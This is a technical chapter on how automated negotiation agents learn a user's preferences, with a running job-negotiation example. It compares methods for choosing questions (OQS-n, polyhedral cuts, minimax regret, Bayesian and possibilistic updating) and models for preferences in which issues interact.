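They tested the agent in a simulated energy cooperative, where households trade electricity. The issues were the amount to buy or sell in each time period, up to 3 kilowatt-hours either way, and the type of energy. The two-period version had 3 issues and 147 outcomes, and the four-period version had 5 issues and 7,203 outcomes. As a baseline, they used a simple rule that gives each level more points the higher the outcomes containing it rank.

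The linear program clearly beat this rule. In the larger version, ranking about 50 outcomes, less than 1 percent of the total, was enough for the estimated order of all 7,203 to match the true order almost perfectly. The smaller version needed a similar number. This makes sense because the number of unknowns grows much more slowly than the number of outcomes. Counting levels gives 17 unknowns in the smaller version and 31 in the larger.

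Tsimpoukis and colleagues also tried a simpler program in which the agent knows the level values and has to find only the weights, as in the job example. It became accurate even faster, but it also started out more accurate. With five equal weights and no comparisons, the correlation with the true utilities was already above 0.7. An agent that knows what the user wants on each issue can thus estimate the user's utilities fairly well before it knows which issues matter most.

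To test how estimation errors affect bargaining, the agent conceded over 180 rounds to an opponent that never accepted. With 50 comparisons, the gap between its offers and those of a fully informed agent, summed over all rounds, averaged 0.12 with the linear program's estimates and 2.56 with the baseline's, or less than 0.001 and about 0.014 of utility per round. The test shows that the agent's offers were close to those it would have made with full information, but because the opponent never accepted, it doesn't show what deals the agent would have reached.

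They also present nonzero slack as a way to catch users' mistakes, but the published program cannot do this. It can always reach zero slack by giving every level of one issue a contribution of 1 and every level of the other issues 0. All outcomes then have a utility of 1, and every comparison holds as a tie, whatever the user said. The simulations did not reveal the flaw because the simulated users made no mistakes. The program also doesn't single out one estimate, so the agent's accuracy depended partly on which zero-slack solution the software returned. Requiring a margin, as UTA does, would rule out the all-ties solution.

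Counting comparisons also underestimates the user's effort. A list of 50 ranked outcomes contains only 49 comparisons between neighbors, but the user has to put the list in order first. By the same halving argument that applies to priority orders, this takes at least 215 yes/no questions in the worst case. An agent does better to choose its comparisons one at a time. In the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, participants compared possible results of an allocation policy and needed about 40 queries on average.

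### What holds for every remaining set of weights

Greco and colleagues argue that picking one utility function from all those that fit the answers is arbitrary, and propose keeping them all. An outcome is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every such function, and possibly preferred if this holds for at least one. Before any questions are asked, an outcome is necessarily preferred only if it is at least as good on every issue. Each informative answer adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones, until the two coincide.

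Checking a trade is easy because the employee's gain or loss is a linear function of the weights, which is always lowest at a corner of the polytope. A trade that causes no loss at any corner therefore causes none anywhere in the polytope. After the priority order and the two further answers, the polytope has five corners. The table shows the employee's gain from two trades at each corner, where 1 is the value of one level on an issue that had all the weight.

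| Salary, bonus, stock, vacation | One level of salary for one each of stock and vacation | One level of bonus for two of vacation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | +0.17 | −0.17 |

The agent can be sure that the employee won't lose by trading stock and vacation for salary, but not by trading two levels of vacation for one of bonus, although this employee would gain a point from the second trade. If the agent relied only on the center of the polytope, it would predict a gain from both trades and miss the difference in certainty.

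An employer's agent can find some good deals without asking how much each issue matters to the employee. Compared with the even compromise of level 5 on every issue, the 64-point outcome gives the employee five more levels of bonus in exchange for one level of stock and four of vacation. Bonus matters more to the employee than either, so an agent that knows only the priority order can propose this deal, confident that the employee will prefer it to the even compromise.

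Toffano and Wilson show that an agent can also discard an option that no single alternative always beats. Suppose the employee can choose among three improvements on level 5: four levels of salary, four levels each of bonus and stock, or a mixture of two levels of salary, two of bonus and one of stock. The mixture beats the salary offer at some of the remaining weights and the bonus-and-stock offer at others, but it never beats both at once. The average of those two offers is two levels each of salary, bonus and stock, which is one level of stock more than the mixture. The better of the two offers is worth at least this average, so the agent can drop the mixture without asking another question. It would need to ask a question to choose between the other two, but this employee values each at 20 points, so either would do.

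## Choosing the question that narrows the possibilities most

The job negotiation has 10,000 outcomes, so an agent could ask the employee to compare any of almost 50 million pairs. Some answers, like the employee's two about amounts, reveal much more than others. An agent that can ask only a few questions needs a way to predict which will be most useful.

### Halving the weights with every answer

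Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2024), in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, rate a question by how much the agent is certain to learn from it. They begin with a prior over all possible weights. Each answer to a question has a posterior set, which contains the weights that fit that answer and all earlier ones. (It is the version space the agent would have after that answer.) The agent can't know which answer it will get, so it looks at the one that would leave the most. If that answer would leave a share f of the current probability, the information potential of a yes/no question is

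I = −log₂ f

The potential is 1 if the question splits the probability in half, and 0 if one of the possible answers would rule nothing out. Suppose the agent opens by asking whether salary outweighs the other three issues combined. If all sets of weights are equally likely, the answer is yes for one eighth of them and no for the rest, so the potential is −log₂(7/8), or about 0.19. A yes would be very informative, but the agent can't count on getting one. If the agent instead asks whether salary outweighs bonus, the potential is 1.

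Their algorithm, OQS-n, finds a sequence of questions for n issues that all have a potential of 1. The first n − 1 questions follow a simple rule:

1. List the issues in any order, and ask whether the first outweighs the second.
2. Add the next issue on the list to the side that turned out lighter, and ask which side is heavier now.
3. Repeat until the question includes every issue.

The agent asks these questions by comparing extreme outcomes. To compare salary with bonus, it offers a choice between an outcome with the top salary and one with the top bonus, each with the worst level of everything else. Swing weighting starts with the same kind of choice. The agent doesn't need to know how much the levels in between are worth.

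Suppose the list is salary, bonus, vacation, and stock. The table shows how the employee would answer, with each side measured in points above the worst possible deal.

| Does salary outweigh … | Salary | Other side | Answer | Volume left | Priority orders left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bonus? | 45 | 27 | Yes | 1/2 | 12 |
| bonus and vacation? | 45 | 36 | Yes | 1/4 | 8 |
| bonus, vacation and stock? | 45 | 54 | No | 1/8 | 8 |

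Drawing weights evenly from the simplex is the same as drawing an independent number for each issue from the same exponential distribution and dividing by the total. The gap between two such numbers also follows that distribution. Given that salary outweighs bonus, salary's lead over bonus therefore behaves like the weight of one more issue. Vacation is as likely to exceed that lead as to fall short of it, so learning which is larger halves the volume. The same holds at every later step.

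After k answers, where k is at most n − 1, exactly 2⁻ᵏ of the volume remains, whatever the person's weights are. No method can guarantee a smaller share, because one of the two answers to any question leaves at least half of the volume that was left before it.

OQS-n can continue after that only if it has the values of all the levels and the issues vary continuously. It finds the two corners of the remaining region that are farthest apart, cuts the region through the midpoint between them and through all the other corners, and looks for two outcomes whose comparison produces this cut. In the job example, the next question could be whether salary and bonus together outweigh vacation and stock. With only ten levels per issue, the agent would have to approximate some of the later cuts.

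### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee for the first n − 1 questions depends on three assumptions. The agent must know the user's best and worst outcomes, which is usually easy to arrange. The user must answer truthfully and without mistakes. The prior must also be uniform, so that half the volume contains half the probability.

The last assumption is doubtful, since real weights seem to be less extreme. Suppose the weights come from separate ratings of the four issues, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who has said that salary outweighs bonus then has only a one in three chance of saying that salary outweighs bonus and vacation together. If they do, the chance of a yes to the third question is only one in four, so that question's potential is about 0.42 instead of 1. Comparisons of single issues depend less on this assumption. If the prior treats all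 issues alike, salary is as likely to outweigh bonus as the reverse, however extreme the weights are.

Magra and colleagues compared OQS-n's guarantee with a simulated agent that picks questions of the same kind at random and skips those it could answer itself. With three to eight issues, the random questions left at least as much volume as OQS-n's guarantee in 74 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the numbers of issues and questions. With four issues, the figure was 86 percent after one question and 76 percent after three.

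They worked out the case of three issues and one question exactly. Of the six possible questions, three compare two single issues and always leave half the triangle of weights. The other three ask whether one issue outweighs the other two combined, and leave a quarter after a yes and three quarters after a no. The random agent beats the guarantee only if one issue has more than half the weight and the agent asks whether that issue outweighs the other two. The first condition is true in three quarters of the triangle, and the agent picks the right question one time in six. The chance of both is 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8, so the guarantee holds 7/8 of the time.

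This makes random questions look worse than they are, because the count includes ties. Half the time, the random agent picks a comparison of single issues and ties with OQS-n. It does worse three times in eight and better one time in eight. On average it leaves 9/16 of the triangle, compared with 8/16 for OQS-n, which is a small difference for a single question.

The questions also get harder to answer. Each one keeps all the issues from the one before and adds another, so with eight issues, the person answering the seventh question has to weigh bundles that cover all eight. People in the rental experiment could handle only three without support. Magra and colleagues did not test the method on people. They also did not test whether a less uncertain agent gets better deals, which they name as the next thing to study.

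### Volume is not precision

The third answer in the job example halved the volume without ruling out any priority order. Suppose the agent had instead compared single issues, as it did to learn the priority order: salary with bonus, stock with vacation, and then salary with stock. Those answers would leave 3 of the 24 orders, which is again one eighth of the volume.

| After three answers | OQS-n | Comparisons of single issues |
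|---|---|---|
| Volume left | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Priority orders left | 8 | 3 |
| Salary | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Bonus | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Vacation | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Stock | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Largest distance between two remaining points | 1.22 | 0.87 |

At the start, the largest distance between two points in the tetrahedron was 1.41, the length of its edges. OQS-n's three questions removed seven eighths of the volume but shortened this distance by only 13 percent, because they left a long, thin region. They established that salary has less than half the weight, which no comparison of single issues can show. But bonus and vacation were always on the same side of the question, so the agent still doesn't know which of the two the employee prefers. It needs to know this to propose the swap that benefits both sides.

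Over a longer series of questions, there is a rough rule relating volume to precision. Because the weights sum to 1, n weights can vary in only n − 1 independent directions. If the region keeps its shape, halving its width in every direction means halving its volume n − 1 times. After k answers that each halve the volume, the width is therefore about

2^(−k/(n−1))

of what it was at the start. Pinning down the weights ten times more finely takes about 3.3 × (n − 1) answers, or 10 for four issues and 23 for eight. A region that becomes long and thin needs more.

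Zilberstein and colleagues show that, however the questions are chosen, the number of comparisons needed to learn a person's weights grows at least in proportion to the number of issues times the logarithm of the precision. As with priority orders, the bound comes from counting the possibilities to tell apart, and finer precision means more possible sets of weights.

The heart-transplant study had six attributes and aimed for an error of at most 0.05. By the rough rule, a twentyfold narrowing in six attributes takes about 22 answers, roughly half the participants' average of 40. The 26 people who finished needed from 17 to 74. Those who gave up answered an average of 8.3 questions, far too few for the method to produce precise weights for most people. An agent whose user has little patience may have to settle for less than precise weights.

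### Cutting through the center

OQS-n keeps the region simple, with only n corners. Other information, such as a preference the user volunteers, can give the region many more faces and corners, and then finding a cut that divides it exactly in half takes much more computation. Polyhedral methods look for a good cut instead of a perfect one, by aiming at the middle of the region. The marketing researchers Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester developed the best-known version in 2004 to learn what consumers want from a product. In outline, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, and Wei and colleagues describe it, the method works like this:

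1. Find the region's analytic center, the point where the product of the distances to all the walls is largest.
2. Fit an ellipsoid to the region, and find the two points where its longest axis meets the region's boundary. Each point is a set of weights.
3. For each of these two sets of weights, find the product that scores highest, among products that score no more than a fixed amount under the weights at the center.
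4. Ask the person to choose between the two products, and keep the part of the region that fits the answer.

The two products usually score about the same at the center of the region, so the cut passes close to it. They appeal to people at opposite ends of the region, so the cut tends to run across its longest direction. This shortens the long, thin regions that choosing questions by volume alone can leave.

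But the method is not guaranteed to find the weights. Wei and colleagues point out that successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which shortens the region in one direction and leaves it long in others. Their coordinate-wise version starts from the smallest ball that encloses the region and makes n − 1 cuts through the ball's center, all at right angles to each other. They prove that each round shrinks the radius of the enclosing ball to at most √(1 − 1/(n−1)) times its previous value. For four issues, this factor is about 0.82 per round of three questions.

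The proof gives a very cautious estimate. Its formula allows up to 36 questions for a tenfold gain in precision with four issues and 210 with eight, compared with 10 and 23 by the rough rule. The method did much better than its bound when Wei and colleagues simulated 100 customers choosing wireless headsets with four attributes. The first task was to learn which attributes each customer liked and which they disliked. The theory allowed up to 39 questions for this, and the simulation took about 10.

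In the same simulation, the coordinate-wise method generally had a smaller worst-case error than the original polyhedral method. However, the simulated customers were almost identical, with standard deviations of only about 0.05 in the weights of three of the four attributes. In another test, which began with an extremely narrow region, the original method's first four cuts were nearly parallel, but the two methods performed similarly after 12 questions. The main benefit of right-angled cuts seems to be protection against a bad start. Their drawback is that the agent fixes the cut first and then has to find two outcomes that produce it. These outcomes can differ slightly on every attribute and be hard to compare.

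Zilberstein and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on randomly drawn weights for six attributes. Random questions failed to reach the required precision within 250 queries. Questions that cut through the analytic center took up to about 50. A third method, sieving, asks the person to sort a random sample of candidate outcomes, then discards every other candidate that the sorting shows to be worse than the current best. It always finishes, but it took more than 100 queries when the required precision was high.

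Combining center cuts with sieving gave the best results. Center cuts shrink the region quickly at first but can stall near the end, so Zilberstein and colleagues begin with them and then switch to sieving. The combination took fewer queries than either method alone and about as many as a search that handles one attribute at a time. That search is close to the theoretical optimum, but it was less accurate than the combination when answers contained errors.

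#### Learning the values of levels

Researchers have also adapted these methods to find the value of each level within a single issue, which matters when the steps between levels are unequal. Zhang and colleagues approximate the value curve by a chain of straight segments. Like weights, the rises over the segments are at least zero and sum to 1, so each answer again cuts a region with flat faces. Because the chain is only an approximation, a truthful answer can produce a cut that excludes the true curve. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by adding the amounts in each question to the chain as new joints. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses the analytic center to choose questions for people who follow prospect theory, a model in which people can give probabilities too much or too little weight.

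Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, use a simpler criterion. They work out the highest and lowest value each amount could still have, and ask about the amount with the widest gap between the two. Suppose that amount is a salary of $110,000, which could be worth anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where $70,000 is worth 0 and $160,000 is worth 1. The agent asks whether the employee would rather have $110,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of $160,000 and a 40 percent chance of $70,000. The gamble is worth 0.6, so either answer halves the gap.

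Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, repeating this process leads to the true curve. In their simulations, the range of possible curves shrank much faster than with randomly chosen amounts or with a polyhedral method. The method learns one curve at a time, so an agent would still need other questions to weigh salary against vacation.

### Asking only what could change the decision

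An agent whose user has to choose between two final offers only needs to know which is better, so it may not need precise weights. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) choose questions on this basis in *UCP-Networks*, first presented in 2001. They define an option's regret, for a given set of weights, as how much less utility it has than the best available option. Its maximum regret is the most utility the user could lose by taking it, over all the weights that are still possible. An agent that has to decide now takes the option with the smallest maximum regret. This smallest value is called the minimax regret.

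Suppose the agent works for the employee and has asked OQS-n's first three questions. The employer then offers a final choice between two more levels of bonus and three more levels of vacation. The remaining region has four corners, and regret is always largest at a corner. As before, one level on an issue that had all the weight is worth 1.

| Salary, bonus, vacation, stock | Value of bonus offer | Value of vacation offer | Regret of taking bonus | Regret of taking vacation |
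|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The maximum regret is 1.5 for the bonus offer and 1 for the vacation offer, so without further questions the agent would choose the vacation. That would be a mistake for this employee, who values the bonus at 6 points and the vacation at 3.

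If the agent can ask one more question, Boutilier and colleagues recommend the one that would lower the minimax regret most if it received the less helpful answer. The next table compares three candidate questions.

| Question | Largest share of the volume an answer could leave | Minimax regret after the less helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do salary and bonus together outweigh vacation and stock? | 1/2 | 1 |
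| Is a level of bonus worth more than a level of vacation? | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Are two levels of bonus worth more than three of vacation? | 3/5 | 0 |

The first two questions have the same information potential, but the first may bring the agent no closer to a decision. The last question has the lowest potential of the three, but its answer settles the decision.

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) gives an even starker example. A person is choosing among three houses, scored on rent, distance from the city center and number of bedrooms, with higher scores better. The scores are (12.7, 5, 3), (13, 3, 2) and (10.5, 3, 2). The third house is never the best choice, because the second has a better rent and is otherwise equal. Only the first two are "possibly optimal", meaning best for at least one set of weights, so the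 agent can ask which of them the person prefers. The first house is best for about 97 percent of the triangle of weights. If the person picks it, the agent learns almost nothing about the weights but has no reason to ask anything else.

Minimax regret also requires no prior, which helps when the agent has no good reason to think some weights are likelier than others. But it can take a lot of computation. Boutilier and colleagues compute it by solving a linear program for every ordered pair of options. Comparing two offers takes only two programs, but comparing all 10,000 outcomes of the job negotiation would take about 100 million, and the agent would have to repeat the calculation for every possible answer to every question it considers. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood* (2025) criticises regret-based methods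 as too slow for real-time use and instead keeps several estimates of the weights to gauge how uncertain the agent still is.

Looking only one question ahead can also make the agent stop too soon, a weakness Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the employer offers two levels of bonus, two levels of vacation or one level of salary. With the same four corners, the minimax regret is 0.5, for the salary offer. The agent could ask the employee to compare any two of the three offers, but one possible answer to each comparison leaves the minimax regret at 0.5. An agent that only asks questions guaranteed to reduce the minimax regret would therefore ask nothing and choose the salary. Yet it could find the best offer with two questions, by asking the employee to compare bonus with vacation and then the preferred one with salary. An agent that reduces volume instead doesn't have this problem,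 because some question can always halve the volume.

Regret also depends on which options the agent compares. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would stay useful as the available transplant policies changed, so they aimed for precision and adapted minimax regret to the same goal in their simulations. Their combined method needed fewer queries, but this is little evidence of how well minimax regret performs at its intended task of choosing from a fixed list.

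Before the talks, a negotiating agent doesn't know what the other side will offer, and it may later have to score any of thousands of outcomes. If the user will answer dozens of questions, the agent should use them to narrow the region of possible preferences in every direction, as the center-cutting methods do. If the user will answer only three or four, halving the region's volume is a reasonable aim, but comparisons of single issues achieve it with easier questions and also reveal which trades to look for. Once the agent has a few specific offers to choose from, it should switch to minimax regret and ask only about differences that could change its choice.

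## When answers are wrong, or fit no hypothesis

If an agent discards every hypothesis that an answer rules out, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the person's true priorities. The agent won't detect the mistake if it only asks questions whose answers it can't already infer.

If each answer independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The agent therefore rules out the true hypothesis about 40 percent of the time. Real error rates may be higher. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same choice between gambles again choose the same option only about 75 to 85 percent of the time. If every answer is equally likely to be wrong, this implies an error rate of 8 to 15 percent and a 57 to 79 percent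 chance of at least one error in ten answers. These figures may be too high for simple questions about issues such as salary and vacation, which are probably easier to compare than gambles.

### Three reasons why no hypothesis is left

When a person's statements contradict each other and the version space is empty, the person may have made a slip or changed their mind, or the model may not fit them.

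A slip is an answer that differs from what the person really prefers. Chen and Liu mention limited attention, mood and misread questions as causes. Spicer and Sanborn found in two experiments that the order of the questions had no effect on how consistently people chose. If the person changes their mind, answers that were right when given may become wrong. If the model doesn't fit, no hypothesis on the agent's list describes what the person wants, even if they answer honestly and consistently. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* gives examples in which honest answers lead the agent to rule out a person's true preferences, because the person follows prospect theory and the agent assumes a different theory.

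Asking the conflicting questions again can help the agent tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Likely result of asking again | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One answer changes and the contradiction disappears | Allow for errors |
| Change of mind | Older answers change and recent ones stay the same | Give older answers less weight |
| Model that doesn't fit | The answers and the contradiction stay the same | Use a richer model |

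Mell and Gratch's rule of dropping the oldest statement suits only a change of mind.

### Adjusting probabilities instead of striking out orders

A Bayesian agent allows for mistaken answers by never ruling out a hypothesis completely. It starts with a prior, which gives each order or set of weights a probability, and a response model, which gives the probability of each answer if a given hypothesis were true. After each answer, the agent multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the likelihood of that answer under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next question.

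The simplest response model gives every question the same error rate. But people choose more consistently when they have a stronger preference, an idea that *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) traces to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which Chen and Liu describe as the most widely used, expresses this in a formula:

P(A chosen over B) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

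Here V is the score the person gives each option. If we use points from the job negotiation as scores, the employee picks the better option 73 percent of the time when the gap is one point, 88 percent when it is two, and 95 percent when it is three.

Suppose the agent is already sure that salary matters most and that stock matters more than vacation. As before, this leaves three possible orders, with bonus second, third or last, and the agent assigns 5, 3, 2 and 1 points by rank. The agent asks whether the employee would rather have one more level of bonus or of stock. The employee prefers bonus but says "stock" by mistake. The likelihood of that answer is 27 percent if bonus is second, 73 percent if it is third and 88 percent if it is last. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior of one third and dividing by the total gives the three orders probabilities of 14, 39 and 47 percent. The employee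 answers the next two questions correctly.

| Answer | Bonus second (true) | Bonus third | Bonus last | Orders left under elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 |
| One level of stock over one of bonus (slip) | 14% | 39% | 47% | 2 |
| One level of bonus over one of vacation | 23% | 53% | 23% | 1 |
| Three levels of bonus over three of stock | 90% | 10% | under 1% | 0 |

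An agent that eliminates orders would stop after the second answer, certain that bonus is third. The Bayesian agent still gives the true order a 23 percent chance, and the third answer raises that to 90 percent. The third answer is stronger evidence than the mistaken one because it involves a larger difference in points. If bonus were third, the employee would give up 3 points by choosing it, and the model assigns that mistake a probability of only 5 percent.

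By this formula, the agent should ask about the widest possible gaps. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) warns that very wide gaps can also make answers unreliable, because people may have no common ground for comparing two very different options. Asking the negotiator to compare three levels of bonus with three levels of stock may therefore be safer than asking for a choice between two extreme outcomes.

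#### Updating weights

The same method works for weights, but the agent can't list them all. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, handle this as follows:

1. Start with a broad normal distribution over the weights.
2. Draw 100 sets of weights from it and group them into 20 clusters to save time.
3. For each option, work out how much utility the person should expect to lose by choosing it over each alternative. Find the option whose largest expected loss is smallest, and ask the person to compare it with its strongest rival.
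4. Assume that the person judges the true difference in utility plus a random error, and update the distribution.
5. Repeat until the expected loss settles down, or for at most 15 questions.

They tested this on 50 simulated problems in which a user had to choose a bundle from 100 items, judged on five objectives. About 24 percent of the answers were wrong. From the sixth question on, the recommended bundle in three quarters of the problems was worth at least 95 percent as much as the best one. A method based on strict elimination used fewer questions, but its recommendations were never worth more than 94 percent of the best bundle, and in three quarters of the problems they were worth at most 90 percent.

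The simulated errors followed the same response model that the agent assumed, which gave the Bayesian method an advantage. Each simulated user also cared about only one of the five objectives, which is far from how most people negotiate.

#### What this approach costs

One drawback is the amount of computation required, because the posterior over weights has no simple formula. Bourdache and colleagues approximate it by repeated random sampling. Their program needed about 4 seconds between questions, which is tolerable in a conversation. *Preference Construction* (2025) instead uses a variational method, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution.

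If all the answers are correct, elimination lets the agent put a firm upper limit on how much the user could lose by its choice. A Bayesian agent also gives up this guarantee and can only state an average loss, which depends on the prior and the response model. The agent may not know how error-prone the user is, for example, so Chen and Liu estimate both the size of the errors and the user's utility function from the answers.

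Adam and Destercke (2021) also object, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, that a Bayesian agent can't detect conflicting answers because it makes its probabilities sum to 1 after every answer. This is true only if the agent discards the total it divides by, which is the probability it gave the answer beforehand. In the job example, that probability was just 25 percent for the third answer. An agent that records these probabilities can notice when a person keeps giving answers it considered unlikely.

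### Allowing for errors without probabilities

An agent can also keep reasoning about the worst case but limit how wrong the answers may be. One option is to limit the number of wrong answers. Wei and colleagues describe a 2013 version by Bertsimas and O'Hair, in which any answer can be treated as reversed, up to a fixed fraction of all the answers. Zhang and colleagues adapt this version to value curves. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) instead limits the total size of the errors, so that a person can be wrong about close comparisons but not about lopsided ones.

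The table applies both limits to the three answers in the job example. The last column uses Adam and Destercke's method.

| Order | Answers it contradicts | Total size of the errors, in points | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus second (true) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Bonus third | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Bonus last | 2 | 7 | 0.09 |

If the agent allows one wrong answer, two orders are left, but if it allows errors of up to 2 points in total, only the true order is left. The agent has to set the limit itself, though, and if the limit is too low, the agent can rule out the true order, just as strict elimination does.

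Adam and Destercke's method replaces probability with possibility, a number from 0 to 1. Every hypothesis starts with a possibility of 1, and the possibilities don't have to add up to a fixed total. The agent attaches a degree of confidence to each answer, such as 0.7. Hypotheses that fit the answer keep their possibility, and the agent multiplies the possibility of the others by 1 minus the confidence, here 0.3, so a confidence of 1 gives strict elimination. Adam and Destercke also consider other ways of combining answers.

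The method also measures inconsistency, as 1 minus the highest possibility of any hypothesis. After the first two answers in the example, the order with bonus third fits both, so the inconsistency is 0. The third answer raises it to 0.7, so the agent can detect that something is wrong. But it can't choose between the first two orders in the table, because this method ignores the size of the gaps.

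To choose an option, the agent takes a weighted average of several worst-case regrets. After the first answer, for example, two orders have a possibility of 1 and the true order has 0.3. The agent gives a weight of 0.7 to the largest regret under the first two orders and 0.3 to the largest regret under all three. Adam and Destercke prove that, as long as the answers don't conflict, this average never rises with a new answer and is never lower than the figure from strict elimination. If the answers are also correct, the user can't lose more than this average by following the agent's recommendation. A wrong answer can break this guarantee even before it causes a conflict, so the method tolerates errors but doesn't limit the user's loss when they occur.

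Adam and Destercke ran 200 simulations in which a user chose among 30 options with four criteria. The user answered correctly 70 percent of the time and at random otherwise, so about 15 percent of answers were wrong. The agent stopped when it detected an inconsistency, when its computed regret reached zero, or after 15 questions.

| Confidence in each answer | Average utility lost |
|---|---|
| 1 (strict elimination) | 0.105 |
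| 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.043 |

Too much confidence did considerable harm here and too little did none, but lower confidence slowed the agent down when all the answers were correct. The agent sometimes detected an inconsistency as early as the third question, but Adam and Destercke do not say what it should do next. A natural step would be to ask the conflicting questions again.

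### Scoring whole outcomes

In *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag (2019) apply Bayesian updating to negotiation without using weights. Their agent treats each outcome's score as a separate unknown. A Gaussian process, a joint normal distribution over all the scores, describes the agent's beliefs about them. Similar outcomes have correlated scores, so an answer about two outcomes also affects the agent's estimates for others.

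In their example, ten outcomes lie along a line, numbered 0 to 9. If the user prefers outcome 7 to outcome 2, the estimate for 7 rises, and the estimates for its neighbors 6 and 8 rise three fifths as much. The estimates for outcome 2 and its neighbors fall by the same amounts. The response model adds random noise to the difference between two scores, and the user reports a tie if the result is small enough.

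Comparisons can reveal how outcomes rank but not their exact scores, so Leahu and colleagues define an outcome's utility as the number of outcomes that score no higher, counting itself. The best of ten outcomes has a utility of 10. This makes every step in the ranking equally valuable, so an agent deciding whether to risk a refusal may misjudge how much it would gain from a better deal.

They compared an agent that chose the most useful question with one that asked at random. When both asked roughly four questions per negotiation, the first obtained a utility of 6.89 and the second 4.22, after a small deduction for every question. With full knowledge of both sides, the agent could have reached 8. This is one small example, and the simulated user never made a mistake, so it doesn't show how well the model copes with wrong answers. The agent also skips any question whose answer follows from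 earlier answers, so it would never repeat a question to check a doubtful answer, even though its updating rule could use the second answer.

Because every outcome has its own score, the model doesn't assume that utility adds up over the issues. But without further assumptions about how the issues combine, the agent would have to keep track of about 50 million pairs of correlated scores for the 10,000 outcomes of the job negotiation.

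### Preferences in which issues interact

Suppose an employee on a low salary would rather have one more level of bonus than one more level of vacation, but on a high salary would prefer the vacation. No additive utility function can represent these preferences. Salary is the same on both sides of each comparison, so its contribution cancels out, and the same option must have the higher utility at both salaries. If the agent asks the employee to compare the two options at each salary, two honest answers rule out every possible set of weights and level values.

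Allowing for slips would not solve this problem. A Bayesian agent that assumes additive utility would treat one of the answers as a mistake. With more questions, it could become very confident in weights that are wrong for one of the two salaries.

Adam and Destercke tested whether their inconsistency measure detects a wrong model. Their simulated users judged each option mainly by its weakest point, while the agent assumed fixed weights. For example, a duck sandwich scores 10 for flavor and 0 for price, and a fish sandwich scores 8 and 4. With a weight of 0.7 on whichever score is lower, the duck gets 3 and the fish 5.2. The measure detected the wrong model when users strongly disliked weak points, but took longer when their preferences were close to a plain average. Since these users also answered at random 30 percent of the time, a high reading alone can't distinguish a wrong model from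 careless answers.

Some systems switch to a richer model during the conversation. *A Dialogue Game for Recommendation with Adaptive Preference Models* (Labreuche, Maudet and colleagues, 2015) describes an adviser that helps someone rank bicycles for a city's sharing scheme. The adviser first recommends one bicycle over another because it is better on three of five criteria. When the user objects that price and weight are very important, the adviser starts to weight the criteria. Later, when the user calls a third bicycle bad on several criteria, the adviser also starts to consider how bad it is. Labreuche and colleagues prove that if one of the adviser's models fits the user, and the user argues consistently, the conversation ends in agreement. So if a consistent user and the adviser fail to agree, none of the models fits. The proof assumes that the user never changes their mind.

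An agent can also check whether its model fits by showing the person what the model implies. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) suggests this for people who can't answer some of the questions. The software finds a model that fits the answers so far, generates examples from it, and asks the person to confirm them.

#### Conditional preference networks

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) represent interacting preferences without numbers in *CP-nets*, first published in 2004. For each issue, the person names the other issues that affect which level they prefer. They then rank the issue's levels for every combination of levels those other issues can take, with everything else held equal. The result is a conditional preference network, or CP-net, in which arrows run from each issue to the ones it influences.

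In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish but red with the vegetables. These three statements rank all four dinners, from best to worst:

1. Fish soup with white wine
2. Fish soup with red wine
3. Vegetable soup with red wine
4. Vegetable soup with white wine

No additive score can produce this ranking, because white wine would have to be worth more than red in the first pair and less in the second.

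CP-nets are easy to fill in when few issues interact, but they contain little information about trade-offs. Boutilier and colleagues point out that knowing someone prefers a higher level on each of two issues isn't enough to tell which issue they would give up for the other. The employee in the job negotiation always wants more of everything, so a CP-net would record only that. It could not express that the choice between bonus and vacation depends on salary, which an agent needs to know to propose a good trade.

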